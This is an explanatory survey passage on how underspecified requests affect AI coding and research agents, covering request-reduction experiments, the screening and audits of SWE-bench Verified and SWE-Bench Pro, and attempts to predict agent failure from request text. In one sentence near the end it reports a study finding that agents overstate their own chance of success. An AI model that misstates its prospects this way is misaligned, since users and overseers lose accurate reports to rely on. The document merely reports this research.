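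Vijayvargiya and colleagues also instructed agents to question the user. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its resolve rate in the Full setting, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% of its own and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The weaker models gained less from the same source of information, either because they asked worse questions or made less use of the answers.

The Interaction setting also made available information that Full lacked, because the simulated user knew which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations in only 9% of tasks, but it resolved 59.5% of those, compared with 37.9% of the others. Those tasks may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the locations.

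### Requests as people write them

The reductions described so far are all artificial, whereas *RealSWE* started from 718 opening messages that developers had sent to coding agents. Of these, 64.2% stated only the problem or the requested feature. Only 5.4% of the bug reports described the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Only 8.9% of the feature requests gave a motivation, compared with 96.1% in those benchmarks.

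The researchers sorted the contents of 381 benchmark tasks into the same kinds of information, then rewrote the tasks to match the mix and casual tone of the real messages. They ran seven models on both versions. The average resolve rate fell 6.4 percentage points, from 46.8% to 40.4%, with drops of 4.0 to 8.0 points for individual models. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

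In a further test with four of the models, the researchers removed one kind of information after another from the bug reports. Removing the steps for reproducing the bug, the details of the software environment, and extras such as links and dates together lowered performance by only 1.8 points. Removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered performance by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was statistically significant for only one model. Casual wording by itself had no consistent effect. A person reporting a bug to an agent probably gains more from briefly stating what should happen than from describing their setup at length, though particular bugs will be exceptions.

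The small overall drop doesn't show that agents can cope with almost any request, because many of the rewritten requests were not especially terse. They averaged 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 of the real messages, and kept the code blocks, error messages and file paths from the problem statement. Some short ones were still clear. One asks the agent to add a "skip-checks" option to a named command, which a programmer who knows the project would understand immediately.

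RealSWE's requests may also contain more information than real ones. Tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come with a list of requirements covering the behaviour the hidden tests check. The researchers merged this list into the task description before dividing it up, so the feature requests probably kept much of it. If a task included a document describing the code's interface, the agent received it unchanged. Few users supply either, so the 6.4 points could understate how much more often agents fail when given a typical first message. However, the developers in those recorded sessions could send a correction after seeing the first result, while the agents in the experiment had only one message to work from.

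Research questions are harder to study because a hidden test can't be used to check whether a long report is right. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web, read documents and write reports with citations. They first collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final question added information. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked the scope (such as a period or place), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, with some lacking more than one.

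Wen and colleagues then made the same kinds of omission in questions from three research benchmarks, for example by replacing the drug class "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". To check that the edited questions looked natural, they applied the same method to the junior researchers' final questions and asked GPT-4o to tell the machine-written versions from the real first attempts. It was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, only slightly better than guessing.

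Three agents answered both versions of the benchmark questions, and another model scored the reports on how well they met the needs expressed in the full question. Omitting even one detail, such as the scope or a technical term, significantly lowered the scores. However, the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before. With all the applicable information removed, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them rose by 0.45 points for one agent and fell by 2.14 for another, and neither change was significant. A reader who checked only the citations would therefore not have noticed that the reports answered the wrong question.

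The agents' searches suggest how this happened. When the question contained less information, agents searched more broadly and drew more of their search terms from what they had learned in training. They found more new documents but made no greater use of them in later searches. The junior researchers all worked in technical fields, so people in other fields may leave out different information.

### Why the results differ so much

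The table also gives each drop as a share of the original success rate, because the experiments started from different success rates and drops in percentage points are therefore hard to compare. AM-Bench and RealSWE report average success per run, while LHAW reports pass@3.

| Experiment | Full request | Reduced request | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Bench, average of six versions | 76.5% | 19.7% | 74% |
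| LHAW, TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 55% |
| LHAW, MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 54% |
| LHAW, SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 20% |
| RealSWE | 46.8% | 40.4% | 14% |

On this measure, the two coding results are fairly close, although one study deleted details that a model had rated as important and the other imitated real users. An agent can often work out what a coding request leaves out because the repository contains a lot of evidence about what the software should do, but an office task may have no such source.

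LHAW's averages also depend on how it selected its final requests, which was partly by how agents had done in trial runs. For MCP-Atlas, it set the mix at 50% requests with outcome-critical gaps, 20% with benign gaps and 30% with varying results. The five models' average pass@3 was about 10% on the outcome-critical requests and 94% on the benign ones. If those two shares had been swapped and the results within each group had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about 69% instead of 44%, so the 44% doesn't estimate how well agents do when information is omitted at random.

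For TheAgentCompany, even the label "outcome-critical" is doubtful. The models solved only 45–63% of the tasks in that group when they had the full request, so some of the failures used to label a gap outcome-critical were probably unrelated to it.

AM-Bench's low scores partly reflect its scoring rules. An agent that stops to ask a sensible question gets no reply, and the run counts as unfinished. In about a third of the failures on tasks with a missing goal, the agent had asked a question. But this doesn't explain most of the drop, because agents succeeded in only about 16% of the runs in which they didn't ask.

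The benchmark also checks whether agents follow a prescribed sequence of steps, so it can count a run as incomplete when few users would regard the task as failed. In one run with ambiguous constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol's report passed the output checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had skipped a call that lists the available tools and had opened a preview dashboard.

These experiments treat the original request as the only correct reading of the reduced one. In AM-Bench, one reduced request is for "a suitable summary" of a file, but the checks still require a line count, so a well-written paragraph fails. The score therefore measures how often agents recover one particular intention, which is appropriate if the user wanted a line count but not if they would have been happy with either a line count or a paragraph. LHAW reduces this problem by discarding requests that had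 turned into sensible new tasks.

Artificially removing information from a request can also remove clues that people naturally leave in. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that annotators had judged underspecified, the real issues contained more code snippets, error messages, file references and steps for reproducing the problem. An agent can run a snippet or search for an error message to work out much of what the writer didn't explain. AM-Bench went further. Its instructions for removing a goal were to delete any remaining clues to the intended result and make sure the tools didn't reveal it.

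Some coding results may also be too optimistic because the tasks come from public projects, and a model may have seen the original issue or its fix during training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder filled in missing details from its internal knowledge, sometimes correctly, and they name leaked data as a possible reason why some models did well in the Hidden setting. A model won't have seen a company's private code during training, so the same missing details could cause more failures there.

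## How coding benchmarks label underspecified tasks

Many coding experiments start from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 screened tasks. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after finding that some of the original SWE-bench tasks were hard or impossible to solve regardless of an agent's coding skill. Other researchers have since reused the rating scale from that screening, so the scale's strengths and faults affect much of what people believe about underspecified coding tasks.

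### How OpenAI screened the tasks

OpenAI had 93 developers who knew Python rate 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test applicants. The developers didn't need prior experience with the projects, but they had time to get to know each one.

Three developers separately rated each task. OpenAI told them to judge the issue text alone, without following its links or reading the discussion below it, because an agent would see neither. They then studied the original fix and the hidden tests, and judged whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. Both ratings ran from 0 to 3, and the developers had to explain each one in writing.

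| Severity | Issue text | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Well specified, and clear what a solution requires | Cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some blanks to fill in, but there is a sensible interpretation | Cover most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, and unclear what a successful solution would look like | Work, but may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
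| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without further information | Too narrow or too broad, or look for something other than what the issue is about |

For each task, OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings on each scale. It removed the task if either of these ratings was 2 or 3, or if a developer had reported another major problem. For example, it removed a task if its issue text was rated 0, 0 and 2.

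Developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for an underspecified description and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI describes its rule as equivalent to removing any task that at least one developer had flagged, so these percentages almost certainly count every task with at least one rating of 2 or 3. About 539 tasks remained, and nearly all of them went into the final 500.

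### An ignored parameter in scikit-learn

OpenAI's instructions use one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, as an example of both a vague issue (level 2) and badly scoped tests (level 3). A user noticed that one of the library's text-processing tools accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it, because the code always uses the value "False". The user ended the report by asking whether they had missed something.

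An engineer could reasonably make the setting work, remove it, or explain in the documentation that it has no effect. The project's developers instead kept it temporarily and added a warning that it would be removed. As OpenAI explains, the hidden test checks for the exact wording of this warning, including the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24. The developers chose that wording in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent therefore fails the test if it makes the setting work or adds a sensible warning in its own words.

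The task has two separate faults. The request doesn't say whether to make the setting work or remove it, which somebody needs to decide because users would care about the result. The test is also too strict because it requires exact wording in the warning, which hardly anyone would care about.

### How well the raters agreed

Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, used the ratings that OpenAI had published to calculate how well its developers agreed. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

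α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of pairs of ratings on the same task that disagree. D_e is the share that would disagree if someone shuffled all the ratings among the tasks. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Alpha is useful because raw agreement looks high whenever one answer is common. If two raters each flag 20% of the tasks, they will agree on 68% of them when flagging at random and on about 76% with an alpha of 0.24.

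When OpenAI's developers rated the tasks, their agreement (alpha) was 0.24 for the issue text and 0.41 for the tests, far below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for reliable labels. (Another passage in the paper gives 0.21 for the issue text.) Oliva and colleagues also fell short of that minimum when they applied the same scales to 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym. Their seven raters, all software engineering researchers, spent about 882 hours on the work and met every week to discuss disagreements. Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue text and from −0.01 to 0.39 for the tests.

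Some of this disagreement probably comes from raters not knowing the software. The team agreed most about tests in a week when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and least when they turned to a project they didn't know well. But the rubric also leaves a lot to the rater's judgment. A rater has to decide whether a missing detail has one sensible interpretation (level 1) or leaves the required result unclear (level 2), and that choice determines whether the task stays in the benchmark.

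When raters disagree this much, keeping the highest rating greatly increases the number of flags. If three raters independently flag a task with probability *q*, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − q)³

If three developers each found 15% of the descriptions too vague (*q* = 15%) and agreed only by chance, this would come to 38.6%, almost exactly OpenAI's figure for underspecified descriptions.

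The real raters agreed slightly more than chance, so each of them must have flagged somewhat more than 15%. The published figures are enough to narrow this down. When three raters split on a task, two of the three possible pairs disagree. The share of tasks with a split is therefore

M = 3(1 − α) × p(1 − p)

where *p* is the average share of tasks that one rater flags. With an alpha of 0.24 and a total of 38.3%, *p* has to be between about 17% and 21%. All three raters can have agreed that the description was inadequate in at most about 6% of tasks. The same calculation for the tests gives 34–46% per rater, with unanimous flags on 17–21% of tasks. These estimates assume that alpha was based on ratings grouped into 0–1 and 2–3, the grouping that Oliva and colleagues describe.

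The 38.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many bug reports a typical developer would find too vague. Using the highest of three ratings still made sense for building a benchmark, because keeping an impossible task makes capable agents look worse than they are, while discarding a good one does little harm when there are plenty of others. OpenAI describes the filtering as probably overzealous. Someone who applies the scale to their own requests has to do extra writing for every false alarm, and might prefer to use the middle rating.

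### Labelling with a model

Human ratings are also expensive. Oliva and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 tasks by hand costs around $100,000, compared with $5.10 for their automated system, SPICE. To judge a description, SPICE gives a language model the issue's title and text, and instructions based on the reasons OpenAI's developers gave for their ratings. It runs the model three times and takes the majority answer. To judge the tests, it also gives the model the original fix and a map of the project's code.

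On 110 of OpenAI's tasks, the best models matched the majority of the human raters 87.3% of the time for the descriptions and 68.5% of the time for the tests. The figure for descriptions is less impressive than it looks, because most raters considered most descriptions clear. By the arithmetic above, a majority flagged the description in between 6% and 26% of OpenAI's 1,699 tasks, so a program that always answered "clear" would have matched the majority in 74–94% of them. That range may not apply to the 110 tasks, which were not a random sample (the researchers took ten from each project where they could).

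Oliva and colleagues also had members of their team review SPICE's labels on 48 tasks. The reviewers accepted 93.5% of its labels for descriptions and 60% of those for tests. But they could read SPICE's answer and reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more willing to agree.

SPICE then labelled 41.5% of the descriptions in 6,802 SWE-Gym tasks as underspecified. This figure is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 38.3%, because SPICE takes the majority of three answers, and a majority rule would have flagged at most about 26% of OpenAI's tasks. Either SWE-Gym has vaguer descriptions or SPICE applied a stricter standard than the developers who labelled OpenAI's tasks.

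The system's most useful feature may be the disagreement between its own runs. For its test labels, the three runs' explanations agreed with an alpha of 0.45 when reviewers accepted the label, but no better than chance when they rejected it. A user could therefore send only the inconsistent cases to a person.

### What the 2026 audits found

The screening of SWE-bench Verified was strict, but it still missed many bad tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

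- 35.5% had narrow tests, which require one particular way of writing the solution.
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description never mentions.
- 5.1% had other problems.

A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, shows how narrow a test can be. The request is for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix happened to add a function called "get_annotation", and the test file imports it by name. An agent that produces the right diagrams without a function of that name will still fail, because the test file stops with an error before it checks any diagrams.

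The wide tests in a sympy task come from a code change that fixed three reported bugs in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The tests cover all three bugs, but the benchmark's description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The engineers audited only tasks that were difficult for a strong model. Faulty tests can make a task difficult, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks, and some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also be faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed, based partly on the fact that three people had checked each one.

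Agents can solve a task even when it is underspecified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff had identified as almost impossible, according to the company. One required a new setting called "edit_only" in the web framework Django, but the task description didn't explicitly ask for that setting. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from Django's release history, so its success is weak evidence that the task was well specified.

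In February, OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its requests appear much more complete. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts wrote its problem statements and lists of requirements, and people also checked the tests for relevance. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

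This audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents with access to the code then investigated each one to tell real gaps from ambiguities that nearby code would resolve. After a researcher reviewed their findings, 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) counted as broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each suspicious task, identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts could be too low.

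OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts, and tests with such low coverage that incomplete work can pass. Low coverage was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Another 23–25% had a different main fault, so underspecified prompts were the main fault in at most about a quarter of the tasks. The true share is probably well below that, because the 23–25% also includes tasks with overly strict tests. The two reviews' counts differed mainly for low coverage and were almost the same for all other main faults combined.

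### Why vague requests and strict tests are hard to tell apart

When a hidden test requires something that the request leaves out, either the test or the request can be considered at fault. OpenAI placed the fault in the test in its February audit, where it called this category "wide tests", but in the request in July, when it renamed the category "underspecified prompts". The category accounts for 26 of the 82 faulty tasks in the February audit, or just under a third.

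In the 2024 ratings, many tasks were flagged for both their descriptions and their tests. The percentages flagged for each fault add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3% of tasks, so at least 31.1% must have had both flags. If the flags had been unrelated, about 23% would have had both. At most 7.2% of tasks had a flagged description but acceptable tests.

The rating procedure may have contributed to this overlap. OpenAI told developers to look at the original code change before rating the description. A rater who knows that the fix added a warning can easily notice that the issue never mentions one, and may then rate both the issue and the test poorly. Knowing the answer could also make a vague issue seem clearer than it was, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

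Whether the request or the test is at fault depends on what the user wanted. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task about a date field that crashes when someone enters a very large year. The request is to stop the crash, but the test also requires the code to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix fails if it returns the values the person entered, even though the field already does this for other invalid dates. Someone who reported the crash probably had no opinion about the return value, so the test seems too strict. But if another program depended on getting "0-0-0", leaving that out of the request would be a serious gap.

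Aggarwal and Hu tried to isolate tasks with overly strict tests. In OpenAI's published ratings, they found 112 tasks where all three developers had faulted the tests but considered the description clear, with no other major problem. They included these tasks in a set of known cases for two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges saw the request and the tests but not the original fix. They had to imagine several competent developers each writing a correct solution without seeing the tests, and decide whether all of those solutions would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both judges answered no.

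On tasks held back for the final check, the judges flagged 65 of the 67 that came from OpenAI's ratings and 35 of the 45 from SWE-Bench Pro that other researchers had repaired because their tests were too narrow. They wrongly flagged 4 of 94 fair tasks. These counts include every flagged task, whether or not the judges found the same fault as the human reviewers. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which counting flags this way overstated detection by as much as 54 percentage points.

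The method flagged 23% of tasks in the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 35% in the full SWE-Bench Pro. The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is higher than OpenAI's estimate for all faults combined, but more than half of those flags were for mild cases, such as a test that accepts only one of several valid orderings.

The researchers then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and regraded 2,186 failed solutions from leading agents. With the looser tests, 61% passed, which raised some agents' resolve rates by 12 percentage points. Some of those solutions may still be wrong, because a looser test can also pass incorrect solutions. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Strict tests therefore probably explain many of the failures, but less than 61% of them.

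Names and file locations are the simplest kind of unstated requirement, and a program can look for them without judging anyone's intentions. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built one and ran it on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software development. In 25 stages, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description didn't give and that an agent couldn't infer. Parts of the software with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Ding also withheld a single hidden name from each of the benchmark's reference solutions, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests no longer compiled.

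How the task descriptions are prepared seems to matter a lot. In four other benchmarks, Ding found the problem in a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or model-written summaries, but in almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

Deleting information from a request can also make a fair test too strict. If a SWE-Bench Pro request names the function that the hidden tests call, the test is fair. Once Pu and colleagues delete the name, an agent that chooses another one fails even if its function works correctly.

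## Whether the text of a request predicts failure

Removing information from a request makes agents fail more often, but this doesn't show that the text of an ordinary request predicts failure. In the removal experiments, the task stays the same and only the request changes. Ordinary requests also differ in how hard the work is, how large the codebase is and how strict the checks are, and these differences can easily affect the outcome more than the wording does.

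Researchers often score such forecasts by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

A cause with a small effect can't support a good forecast. Suppose half of all runs start from a full request and half from a reduced one, and the forecaster knows only which kind each run had. With the average success rates in RealSWE (46.8% for full requests and 40.4% for reduced ones), the AUC would be about 0.53. With those for MCP-Atlas in LHAW (96% and 44%), it would be about 0.81. LHAW chose its reduced requests partly because agents had failed on them, so the AUC for ordinary coding requests is probably closer to 0.53.

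### Forecasts from grammar and code structure

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed 45,769 coding tasks from 1,553 repositories. One agent, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, had tried each task 4.8 times on average and solved 67.5% of the tasks at least once. The researchers trained a statistical model on 80% of the tasks to predict which ones the agent would solve at least once, then tested it on the rest.

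The model used three groups of features. Request features describe the request's length and grammar. Repository features include file count and folder depth. Patch features include how many lines the patch, meaning the reference fix, deletes and how many separate places it edits.

| Features used | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 27 | 0.599 |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 |
| Patch | 13 | 0.846 |
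| Repository and request | 41 | 0.839 |
| Patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

Someone about to delegate a task has no patch yet, so the results for predictions based on the repository matter most to them. Using the request's text as well as the repository didn't improve the AUC.

The request features measure grammar, so this doesn't show that the content of a request is unimportant. They count things like pronouns, chains of words joined by "and", and phrases that could attach to more than one word. In "Pull together last month's sales numbers and send them to the team", they would count the pronoun "them", which nobody is likely to misread, but would not detect that "sales" and "the team" are unclear. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that their features can't distinguish harmful ambiguity from ambiguity that context resolves.

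The source of the requests may also matter. About 79% of the tasks, before some exclusions, came from SWE-Smith, a large collection of coding tasks. The paper doesn't say who or what wrote their descriptions. If a model wrote many of them in a similar style, they would vary less than requests from people, and wording might predict failure better in ordinary use.

The repository score, however, may overstate how well the model would predict failure on a new project. The researchers split the data by task, with an average of 29 tasks per repository, so the training data probably included other tasks from most of the repositories in the test. A combination such as file count and folder depth can be nearly unique to one repository. The model could then learn how often the agent succeeds there without learning what makes a repository difficult. Its predictions would still be useful, but only to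 a team with a record of past runs on the same code.

Request features seem to matter more for tasks of middling difficulty than for the easiest or hardest tasks. In 70.3% of the 575 test tasks with a predicted chance of success near the average, at least one request feature was among the five features that contributed most to the prediction. The figure was 26.8% for the easiest tenth of tasks and 6.8% for the hardest tenth.

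However, half of the 54 features describe the request. If the features were ranked at random, at least one request feature would reach the top five about 97% of the time, so even 70.3% is lower than chance. In tasks near the average, the repository and patch features also have weak effects or cancel out, which makes it easier for a minor feature to reach the top five. The largest contribution from a request feature was typically only about 40% of the largest from the other groups. These figures also describe what changed the predictions, and don't show that the request made them more accurate.

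### Forecasts from ratings of content

A better test would rate what the request contains. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this with a method from exam scoring called item response theory. It gives every agent an ability and every task a difficulty, and estimates the chance of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The researchers first estimated agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties from past results. They then trained a second model to predict a task's difficulty from ratings, so that they could estimate the difficulty of tasks no agent had tried.

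For the version based on the request alone, Claude Opus 4.6 read the task description and gave 15 ratings. Four concern gaps in the description: how clear the task, the steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour are, and how complete the information is. Most of the others concern the work itself, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. To rate the repository, GPT-5.4 explored the code without trying to solve the task.

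The table gives AUC on four coding benchmarks. GSO tasks involve making software run faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks involve working in a command-line terminal. Each row after the first adds information to the row above.

| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
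| Request | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The request scores can't be compared directly with the 0.599 from grammar, though they look far better. Al-Haque and Johnson used one agent, while Ge and colleagues combined results from strong and weak agents. A forecast based only on which agents are strong can score well on such combined data.

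Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show why. Take one successful run and one failed run, which may involve different agents and tasks. Under the exam-scoring model,

AUC = P(ability₁ − difficulty₁ > ability₂ − difficulty₂)

where 1 marks the successful run and 2 the failed one. If the forecast gives every task the same difficulty, the difficulties cancel and only the abilities are left. In their data from 17 benchmarks, this forecast reached an AUC of 0.715, although it contained no information about any task.

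The fair baseline is therefore the first row of the table. Rating the request added about 0.06 to 0.07 to it on three benchmarks and nothing on GSO, and inspecting the repository added at most another 0.017. The standard rating prompt for Terminal-Bench also included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard, which may help explain why the request was so predictive there. Ge and colleagues don't report how much the four ratings of clarity and completeness contributed, so some or most of the gain may have come from recognizing difficult tasks rather than unclear requests.

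To avoid the problem with AUC, Krsteski and Meyer tested whether forecasts ranked the tasks within a benchmark correctly by difficulty. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated. They gave their predictor only information available before a run, such as the task description, the tools, and the uncertainty of several language models when given a model's written reasoning about the task. The correlation was 0.399 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, but only 0.225 on a benchmark it hadn't seen. Using only the length of the description gave a correlation of about 0.1.

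*Messier* (2026), which describes a collection of agent results from many benchmarks, reports a correlation of 0.263 using only the text of the instructions and 0.298 with additional information about the task. The text therefore carries some information about difficulty, but not much.

### What the request leaves out

A forecast of failure can be much better if it compares the request with the solution. Lee, Jung and Nam (*DARE*, 2026) predicted how often agents failed on 2,594 tasks from SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of newer issues. They measured failure across 20 to 125 combinations of model and harness, depending on the group of tasks. To predict failure in each group, they trained the predictor on the other groups.

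They also measured how strongly different kinds of information correlated with failure:

| Kind of information | Correlation with failure |
|---|---|
| Issue text: length, readability, error messages, steps to reproduce | 0.052 |
| Gap between issue and solution: how much the issue has in common with the patch and tests | 0.347 |
| Patch: size and complexity of the change | 0.412 |
| Repository context: file paths, dependencies, history of changes | 0.030 |

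The issue text alone was almost no help in predicting failure, but comparing it with the solution to see what it lacked helped a fair amount. Part of this may reflect the size of the job, because a larger patch is likely to contain more names that the issue never mentions.

Error messages and steps to reproduce may still help, despite the near-zero figure for the issue text. People may write more of them when a bug is hard, which would hide their benefit. RealSWE is better evidence on this because it removed such details from otherwise identical requests, but it also found only a small effect for most of them.

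The weak result for repository context makes it more plausible that the 0.839 from Al-Haque and Johnson depended on recognizing particular repositories. This is only slight evidence, though, because the two studies measured different repository properties.

Aggarwal and Hu found a larger difference when they compared requests with tests. Their two model judges had flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose hidden tests would reject some correct solutions. The table gives the average resolve rate of the benchmark's 30 leading entries, with tasks grouped by how long OpenAI's raters estimated a fix would take.

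| Estimated time to fix | Tests not flagged | Tests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 93% | 41% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 85% | 32% |
| Over an hour | 68% | 16% |

The resolve rate was more than 50 percentage points lower for flagged tasks in every row, compared with a 25-point drop from the quickest fixes to the slowest. The judges flagged 13% of the quickest tasks and 58% of the slowest, so flagged tasks may also be somewhat harder within each row. Still, a mismatch between the request and the checks seems to be a strong warning sign, though a forecaster can only see it if they know the checks.

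SWE-bench Verified can't show whether OpenAI's ratings of the descriptions predict failure equally well, because the screening removed the tasks with poorly rated descriptions. Similar ratings are also difficult to get from a model. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) compared a model's judgements with the human labels for all 1,699 screened tasks. With the best of three prompts, the model flagged only 40% of the descriptions that people had flagged, and people had flagged 66% of the descriptions it flagged. Low agreement among the human raters probably explains some of the misses.

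When the model could also see the patch and tests, it caught 10% of the flagged descriptions, although 83% of its flags were correct. Knowing the answer may have made vague descriptions look clear.

### Issue quality in real projects

Benchmark tasks differ somewhat from requests in everyday work. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) studied 3,180 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent wrote in response to issues. GPT-5-mini scored each issue from 0 to 5 on 32 criteria, including clarity, ambiguity, scope and guidance on how to check the result. The scored text included any comments posted before Copilot started work.

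A statistical model then used these scores and other information about the context to predict whether the project would merge the pull request, meaning accept the code. Its median AUC was 0.72. All the pull requests came from Copilot, so differences between agents probably contributed little to this score. Still, projects closed about 31% of the pull requests that the model predicted they would merge.

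Projects merged more pull requests when the issue was short, self-contained and narrow in scope, and when it pointed to the relevant files or suggested an approach. They merged fewer when the issue mentioned outside dependencies, configuration or possible risks.

These are correlations, and many may come from the task rather than the writing. For example, one criterion is whether the work is small enough for a single automated change, and another is whether it is a common task that agents know well. A short issue may lead to a merge because the task is easy. Deleting the mention of an outside service from an issue wouldn't make the code less dependent on that service.

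Merging is also an imperfect measure of success. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) cites research by Peralta and colleagues showing that projects sometimes reject an agent's work because it doesn't fit their workflow or because the agent doesn't explain its reasoning. Conversely, a reviewer may correct a pull request before merging it, so a merge doesn't prove that the agent understood the issue.

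METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried a broader rating in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Three people labelled tasks for "messiness", meaning features of untidy real work that seemed likely to make tasks harder for models. Agents tended to do badly on tasks that were both messy and long. But messy tasks were usually long, and very few short tasks were messy, so it is hard to tell how much messiness itself mattered. The researchers chose the features partly because they seemed to cause problems for models of the time, and warned that the ratings might work less well for much later models.

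### What a delegator can forecast before the work starts

A delegator who has only the request and repository can roughly guess which tasks are riskier, but can't reliably estimate the chance of failure. According to Lee and colleagues, the best version of Krsteski and Meyer's predictor identified the harder of two tasks about 60% of the time on held-out benchmarks, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even with access to the patch and the tests, Lee and colleagues' own predictor missed the actual failure rate by 12 to 25 percentage points on average.

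Past results on similar tasks should improve predictions of whether an agent will fail. Krsteski and Meyer's predictions were clearly better when they had results from the same benchmark, and in Al-Haque and Johnson's study, knowing the repository helped far more than knowing how the request was worded. A team may therefore learn more from a record of which tasks its agent has completed in a project than from a general score for how clearly requests are written.

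A developer who knows the code may also be able to guess how large and scattered the change will be. Patch size and spread were among the best predictors, but these studies measured them from finished patches, so they don't show how well people can estimate them in advance.

A user could also ask the agent to estimate its own chance of success before any work begins. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) studies such estimates. The agents were overconfident, so a high estimate is not a good reason to skip other checks.

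Before an agent starts, it is impossible to predict which of several identical attempts at a task will fail. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, 17.7% of tasks had both successful and failed runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore treats a task's difficulty and a particular run's outcome as separate questions.

Unlike text-based predictors, a delegator often knows what result they want, so they can check whether the request omits a required format, file or behaviour. Results from Lee and colleagues and from Aggarwal and Hu suggest that such omissions are a better indicator of the risk of failure than length or grammar.

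## Rating a request before handing it over

A delegator who knows what result they want can check a request for gaps in five steps:

1. List what the request has to convey.
2. Mark each gap.
3. Score each gap by how much a wrong guess would matter and how easily the agent could guess right.
4. Combine the scores into an overall severity from 0 to 3.
5. Delegate the task, repair the request or keep the task.

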